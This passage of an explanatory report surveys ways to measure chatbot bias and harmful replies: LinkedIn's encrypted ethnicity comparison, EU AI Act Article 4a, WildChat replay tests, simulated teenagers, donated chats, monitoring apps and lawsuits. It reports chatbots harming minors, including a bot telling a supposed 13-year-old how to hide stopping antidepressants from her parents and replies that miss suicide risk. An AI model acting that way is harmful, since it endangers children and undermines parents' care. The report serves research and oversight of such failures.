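The old model gives a wrong answer in 2.1% of all conversations, and 5% of conversations involve the minority. The minority's error rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the wrong answers went to the minority, to 42%, if all of them did. That range is too wide to be useful. In an area where the minority has 90% of the conversations and the overall error rate is 3.8%, its rate can't exceed 4.2%. Bounds therefore work best in segregated areas, but they work only if the users in each area resemble its residents.

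Statisticians use the term partial identification for calculating the range in which a quantity must lie when the data can't determine its exact value. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this method to the harder question of whether a decision would have changed if the person's race had been different. It calculates bounds for COMPAS, a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending. Such bounds show the uncertainty that a single figure from a doubtful guess would hide, but they will often include zero, in which case the developer can't tell whether a gap exists.

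### Outside parties and LinkedIn's encrypted comparison

A company can also keep the sensitive attribute away from the people who hold its users' results. Osoba and colleagues describe two earlier systems that use outsiders for part of the work. Airbnb measures differences in how often hosts accept bookings, and an outside organisation does the calculation. Meta also relies on outsiders to compare how it delivers advertisements, and adds noise to the totals. Using outsiders prevents the company from building its own list of users by race, but users must trust another organisation. That organisation must also obtain the attribute, and any guesses it makes have the same faults as anyone else's.

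LinkedIn does the whole calculation itself but divides it between two teams that exchange only encrypted data. One team estimates ethnicity, and the other runs the product being tested.

1. The first team calculates each member's chances of belonging to six racial and ethnic groups, using BISG and the survey answers. Before using the survey, it replaces about 5% of the answers with wrong ones at random, a form of differential privacy with an ε of 4.5. It also blurs the most confident estimates.
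2. It encrypts the estimates and the member numbers, and deletes its readable copy.
3. The product team encrypts its own member numbers and test results. Each team adds a second layer of encryption to the other's member numbers, so that they can match the rows without learning who is in them. They then delete the numbers.
4. The first team unlocks the estimates, which no longer have identities attached, and uses them to weight the encrypted results. It relies on homomorphic encryption, as SealCall does, so it never sees the results themselves.
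5. The product team decrypts only the final figures for each group.

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 4.5 is high for a privacy guarantee used alone, and they rely mainly on the encryption and prompt deletion for protection. On artificial data with known answers, the system's most complicated calculation was correct to within 0.0003. Testing and debugging took at least ten times the resources needed for a comparable single-party system.

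LinkedIn has reported results for two AI systems, one that ranks members and one that recommends items to them. The test of the ranking system combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group to get enough comparisons. It did not find this group ranked unfairly high or low at any of the top six positions. For the second system, the quality of recommendations did not differ significantly among the six groups.

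These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they sound. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, but two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals also do not account for errors in the ethnicity estimates, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that vague estimates bias measured disparities towards zero.

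The tests also left out everyone outside the United States and residents of certain states with privacy laws, so the fairness checks did not cover the people whose data the law protected most. In the second test, every group's score was less than 80% of the score for the full test data, probably because of these exclusions.

A chatbot's developer could use the same design to compare a different outcome, such as whether a classifier flagged a reply to each user. If the groups were defined by illness, a hospital might replace the first team, since it already knows its patients' diagnoses. That would avoid guessing who is ill, but the comparison would cover only that hospital's patients who also used the chatbot.

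### What the AI Act permits

European law now gives developers a specific way to use real special-category data for this purpose. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It can therefore cover a general chatbot. The article already applies, although the same regulation delayed most of the high-risk rules.

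The permission is an exception, and the processing must be strictly necessary. For an ordinary chatbot, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Less protective advice to some patients with eating disorders would surely qualify, but slightly duller recipes would not. The developer must also meet six conditions:

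- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the developer applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
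- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Under the first condition, a developer should probably try invented profiles before using real people's data. If different signals give contradictory answers, as they did for Tonneau and colleagues, the developer has a good argument that invented profiles are not enough. The ban on access by other parties makes it hard to use an outside organisation, as Airbnb did, and it is unclear whether sending that organisation encrypted data it can't read would break the ban. Because of the deletion rule, as with the deadlines for children's data, the developer won't have the old records when it tests its next model.

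The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, which recommended keeping the strict necessity test, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The GDPR still applies alongside the new article. Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias in an ordinary chatbot, so developers can still avoid learning whether theirs is biased.

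### Whether to infer sensitive traits at all

Some people object to the guess itself, however well the company protects it. A user who has chosen not to state her ethnicity may resent a company estimating it from her surname, especially if the guess is wrong. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI's study of users' names, acknowledges that names do not reliably reveal demographic traits. Osoba and colleagues add that someone might identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, or use a dataset collected for fairness to discriminate, and that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. A correct guess can do more harm than a wrong one, as when monitoring software outed students to their schools.

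The reply is that not knowing which groups users belong to protects no one, because a bias that nobody can measure will remain. The argument is stronger for language models, because a model may already be inferring users' group membership and reacting to it, even if its developer refuses to estimate it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models picked up signs of identity from users' writing and applied different standards of medical care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

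For ethnicity, the reply seems right if the company keeps no estimate for any individual and publishes only figures for large groups. It is much less convincing for sexual orientation or mental illness, because software would have to infer these from what people wrote in private, and a single leaked label could seriously harm someone. Tests with invented profiles are a better starting point for these traits, even though they reveal less about real users.

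LinkedIn lets members refuse the use of their data for these tests, according to its earlier report, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024). This answers part of the objection, but members who opt out are also missing from the comparison. If people whom a system has treated badly are more likely to refuse, the measured gap will be too small.

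## Finding misbehaviour without the developer's logs

Researchers, parents and regulators can rarely read a developer's logs, and a developer that keeps only counts from children's conversations can't read the conversations either. They have to look for harmful replies elsewhere, such as in chats that users have made public, in tests where someone pretends to be a child, or in what families are willing to share.

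### Public chats

The researchers in Anthropic's pilot tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built it by offering free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, from April 2023 to May 2024. Users first had to agree, on two separate screens, that Zhao's team could publish their chats.

OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use WildChat for Deployment Simulation, its method of replaying old conversations with a new model. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic, which only OpenAI could measure.

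Williams and colleagues found that 95% of the predictions made from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the predicted rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real rate is therefore probably between about 1 and 110. This is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a failure has doubled. For three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

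An outsider would predict somewhat less accurately than OpenAI, which ran the models with the same safety software as the live service and used a grader that could read their reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 (these averages cover more models than those of Williams and colleagues). Predictions were much worse for failures connected with using tools, which are rare in WildChat's mostly short chats.

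The method also can't reliably detect very rare failures. In a sample of 100,000 replies, the test has a 95% chance of finding at least one case only if the true rate is about 0.003% or higher. The harmful reply in the hypothetical service occurs about once in 500,000 replies (0.0002%), so the test would have an 82% chance of missing it even if every WildChat user were a minor.

Nobody knows how many of WildChat's users were minors. They had no accounts, and Zhao and colleagues don't mention age when they describe the consent steps. The researchers think most users probably came from the IT community, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.93% of turns for sexual content but only 0.05% for self-harm. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 final messages would include about 50 flagged for self-harm.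 Sheahan and Carroll's comparison didn't break down results by age, so it isn't evidence that WildChat can predict failures among children.

A researcher could have a model guess which users are young. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, used a model to pick out Reddit posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as mentions of exams and parental rules. The researchers treated the model's answers as a screening label, not as verified ages. WildChat's short conversations would offer fewer clues.

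Chats from schools would be a better source, but some of these exclude children too. Everyone who used the educational chatbots in *EduWild* (2026) had to confirm that they were at least 18. *MinorBench* (2025) did use school data, including 26,525 prompts from a teaching chatbot that several teachers used. The data included sexual questions, insults and one student's question, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" Adults' chats are unlikely to contain that question, but researchers can see it only if a school or its supplier shares the logs.

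### Pretending to be a child

Testers can avoid using children's data by playing the child themselves or having a model do it. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers in difficulty, a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another model judged the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. In 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, the failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the chatbots were told that the user was aged 13 to 17 and instructed to put the teenager's safety first.

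The instruction reduced some failures much more than others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these came up.

The researchers could also change one thing at a time, which is impossible with logs. For example, when a chatbot refused to diagnose a teenager, they copied the conversation and continued it twice, once with the teenager accepting the refusal and once with the teenager pushing back. Pushing back raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and 9.9 with it. Some chatbots also saved their reasoning, which occasionally identified a risk but then called for skipping or delaying a step such as suggesting a counsellor, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

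Other testers have posed as children themselves. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) held 75 conversations with 25 chatbots about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians, who didn't know which chatbot they were judging, found 83.3% of the general assistants' responses appropriate but only 22.2% of the companion chatbots'. For CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), campaigners wrote 60 prompts for three invented 13-year-olds and sent each one to ChatGPT 20 times. They judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

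For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and talked to 50 Character.AI bots for about 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful replies. One bot, playing a Star Wars character, told a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl how to keep her parents from finding out that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

These rates are not prevalence, because the testers chose the situations. Prevalence is the product of two numbers:

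prevalence = share of conversations in which the situation arises × share of those in which the model replies badly

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 conversations on the hypothetical service, a child mentions a worry she might hide from a parent, and that in 2% of those conversations the model encourages her to hide it. The prevalence of this failure is then 1 in 50,000 conversations. A tester who wrote only conversations of this kind might correctly report a failure rate of 2%, which is a thousand times higher, and one who picked the hardest versions might correctly report 40%.

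The studies' methods make the rates even harder to interpret. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and scenarios averaged about nine versions each. In the conversations where they compared accepting help with declining it, the failure rates without the instruction were only 19.9% and 23.7%. CCDH ran the same 60 prompts 20 times each, which measured how consistently ChatGPT answered them but adds little evidence about other prompts. ParentsTogether Action dropped 24 of its 50 bots after the first 15 minutes because they were not responsive enough, and its testers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves.

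A simulated child may also behave differently from a real one. Clinicians rated the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* as realistic, but no teenager checked them. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which simulates children aged 7 to 11, lists using a model in place of real children as a limitation. Testers who use a chatbot through its API may also get a different version from the one teenagers get in the app.

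Simulated children are therefore best for comparing chatbots and for finding what makes a known failure worse. They can also show that a failure exists, since that takes only one bad reply.

### Donated chats

Donated chats show what real children wrote and what the chatbot answered. For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 344 conversations from 15 people, 11 of them aged 13 to 17. A parent first consented on a video call and confirmed it by email. The teenager then agreed, exported the chats with a researcher's help, and chose which parts to hand over.

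Three researchers divided the chats into 3,999 short exchanges, read them, and labelled 918 (23%) as unsafe. This figure does not measure how often the models misbehaved, because the teenagers chose what to share and some of the labels concern what the user did, such as relying on a chatbot to interpret a relationship.

The reading was more useful for discovery, turning up seven kinds of risk missing from the researchers' original list of 84, including chatbots that introduced a sexual undertone unprompted. A classifier built from the original list might have missed them. On a larger set of real and invented exchanges, OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 score of 0.09 out of 1 at detecting risks to young people, and the best existing tool scored 0.73.

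Researchers can't scale up this approach to find rare failures. To have a 95% chance of catching one case of the harmful reply in the hypothetical service, they would need about 150,000 conversations. Yu and colleagues obtained 23 conversations per person, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 6,500 young people. The $15 gift cards alone would cost nearly $100,000, and each person would need an individual video call.

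Requiring parental consent also affects which teenagers take part in a study. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) interviewed teenagers who moderate communities on the chat platform Discord. The study at first required emailed proof of a parent's consent, which put off many teenagers who didn't want their parents to know about their moderating. A few warned that the rule would favour those with supportive, educated parents. The ethics board then let 13- to 17-year-olds take part without parental consent, because the study posed minimal risk and collected no identifying information. A study of chatbot conversations could hardly meet those conditions. But parental consent is hardest to get for teenagers who hide their chats from their parents, and those chats matter most to a study of secrecy.

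Adults who donate also choose what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity.

People who donate their data can't consent for others who appear in it. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) studied donated social media archives that contained messages from friends who had never agreed to take part. Software removed the identifying details, and the researchers never read the donated material. A chatbot has no privacy to protect, but a girl's chats with one may describe her mother's drinking or a friend's pregnancy. Researchers who protect these people by not reading the chats lose the main benefit of donations, which is the chance to notice an unexpected failure.

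### Data from monitoring apps

Aura sells an app that parents install on a child's phone or tablet. According to the study protocol *Technology Effects and Child Health*, the app records which apps the child uses and when, whom the child contacts, what the child searches for, and what the child types. The typed text gives researchers a large sample of children's messages to chatbots.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. About three-quarters of the 42,355 "user-app-days" (everything one person typed into one app in a day) came from 13- to 17-year-olds. Young people used the chatbot as a tool, such as for homework, on 62% of user-app-days. Violence came up on 15%, sexual role-play on 15%, romantic role-play on 8%, and requests for support with sadness or anxiety on 3%.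 Violence and role-play came up more often among younger users than older ones. At 16 and 17, only 2% to 8% of user-app-days involved sexual or romantic role-play.

The same data can sound more alarming. In December 2025, before the study came out, Aura (2025) announced that children use AI for companionship 42% of the time and that just over a third of those chats turn violent. It reported that sexual or romantic role-play peaks at age 13, at 63% of conversations. The announcement describes a dataset of about the same size, and the figures are compatible, since just over a third of 42% is about 15%. The 63% presumably also refers only to companion chats. The announcement doesn't make these denominators clear, and Axios' *AI companions* (2025) later presented the companionship and violence figures as survey responses, although Aura had taken them from children's devices.

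Aura has a commercial interest in these numbers because worried parents are its customers. Several Aura employees co-wrote the study with researchers at the University of North Carolina. The published paper is the better source because it defines its categories and was peer reviewed. Its "violence" category includes a punch in a fictional fight, and it counts a whole day as violent after a single mention.

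The families are not typical either. Parents paid from about $5 to $16 a month for the app, and they or their children had to turn on a special keyboard. Maheux and colleagues suggest that children with less supervision may have more risky conversations. The sample could also overstate the risk, because some parents may buy the app after noticing a problem. Parents supplied the ages, which contain errors such as eight users listed as one year old. The study also left out chatbots built into apps with another main purpose, such as the one in Snapchat.

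The keyboard's biggest limitation for finding misbehaviour is that it records only the child's words. If a child types a violent message, Maheux and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot started the violence, joined in or tried to stop it.

This monitoring intrudes heavily on children's privacy. Parents accepted terms that allow research on de-identified data, and an ethics board waived any further consent, so the researchers did not have to ask the children. They sent the typed text to OpenAI's models for labelling, under an agreement that OpenAI would not keep it. Monitoring can also strain family relationships. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, about a quarter of parents reported that an alert had harmed their child's trust in them.

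### Surveys, incident reports and lawsuits

Researchers can use surveys to reach children whose parents would never install a monitoring app, and to ask them about harm directly. Maheux and colleagues cite a survey in which a substantial minority of young users said a chatbot had pressured them, asked for uncomfortable personal information or encouraged risky behaviour, often unprompted. Many surveys cover only use. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, found that 15% of young people turned to AI after a sexual interaction online, but this doesn't show whether the AI gave them good advice.

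Children can report only what they recognise as harmful, and surveys can't measure rare failures accurately. Suppose the hypothetical service has 100,000 young users and its 240 harmful replies a year all go to different children. A survey of 1,500 users would include about four of those children. If 1% of the other respondents ticked the wrong box or answered as a joke, they would add about 15 false reports.

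Public posts contain more detail than survey answers, but they come only from people who choose to write. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares parents' and teenagers' Reddit posts about AI companions and finds that their accounts differ. The researchers did not ask the posters, many of whom were minors, for consent. They paraphrased every quotation and withheld their labelled data because the data could help someone profile individual teenagers.

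Incident reports and lawsuits contain the most detail about individual cases. The Raine complaint, for example, includes classifier scores that no survey or simulated child could have revealed. But a complaint contains only what one side chose to include.

Cases like this can't show how often AI systems misbehave. The suits against OpenAI over children's deaths come from families who found the chats, connected them with a serious harm and hired a lawyer. A harmful reply whose only effect was a missed breakfast won't reach a court. Incident databases also depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem, as happened with Bondu's toys.

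A company may not need to know how often its AI system misbehaves before it acts. Character.AI restricted chatting to adults after lawsuits from parents and tests by several groups, according to ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform to go 18+*.

### Comparing the substitutes

| Source | Realism | Coverage of minors | Can it give a rate? | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
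| WildChat | Real users, but old and mostly short chats | Unknown | Yes, roughly, for common failures among users in general | Low, since users agreed to publication |
| Simulated minors | Real replies to an invented child | Any age that a tester can imitate | Only for the situations tested | Almost none |
| Donated chats | Real on both sides | A few teenagers from willing families | No | High for the donors and the people they mention |
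| Monitoring apps | Real, but only the child's words | Thousands, including some under 13 | For topics, but not for bad replies | Very high, and the parent decides |
| Surveys | What children remember and admit | Broad, if the sample is good | For harm that children recognised | Low |
| Incident reports and lawsuits | Real, sometimes with the full text | Mostly severe cases | No | High for the family, and often public |

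Researchers can combine two of these sources to estimate prevalence. In the monitoring data, young people sought support for sadness or anxiety on about 3% of user-app-days. If simulated teenagers seeking such support received a harmful reply on 1% of days, the combined rate would be 0.03%, or about one user-app-day in 3,300. This estimate assumes that families who buy Aura's app resemble other families, and that simulated teenagers write like real ones.

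A developer could check the second assumption without releasing any conversations. It could run the simulated conversations through its version for teenagers, compare the rate of harmful replies with the rate real teenagers get when they raise the same subjects, and publish only the difference. Sheahan and Carroll made this kind of comparison for WildChat, and they encourage other developers to check public datasets in the same way. A developer doing this for teenagers would still have to examine some of their real conversations.
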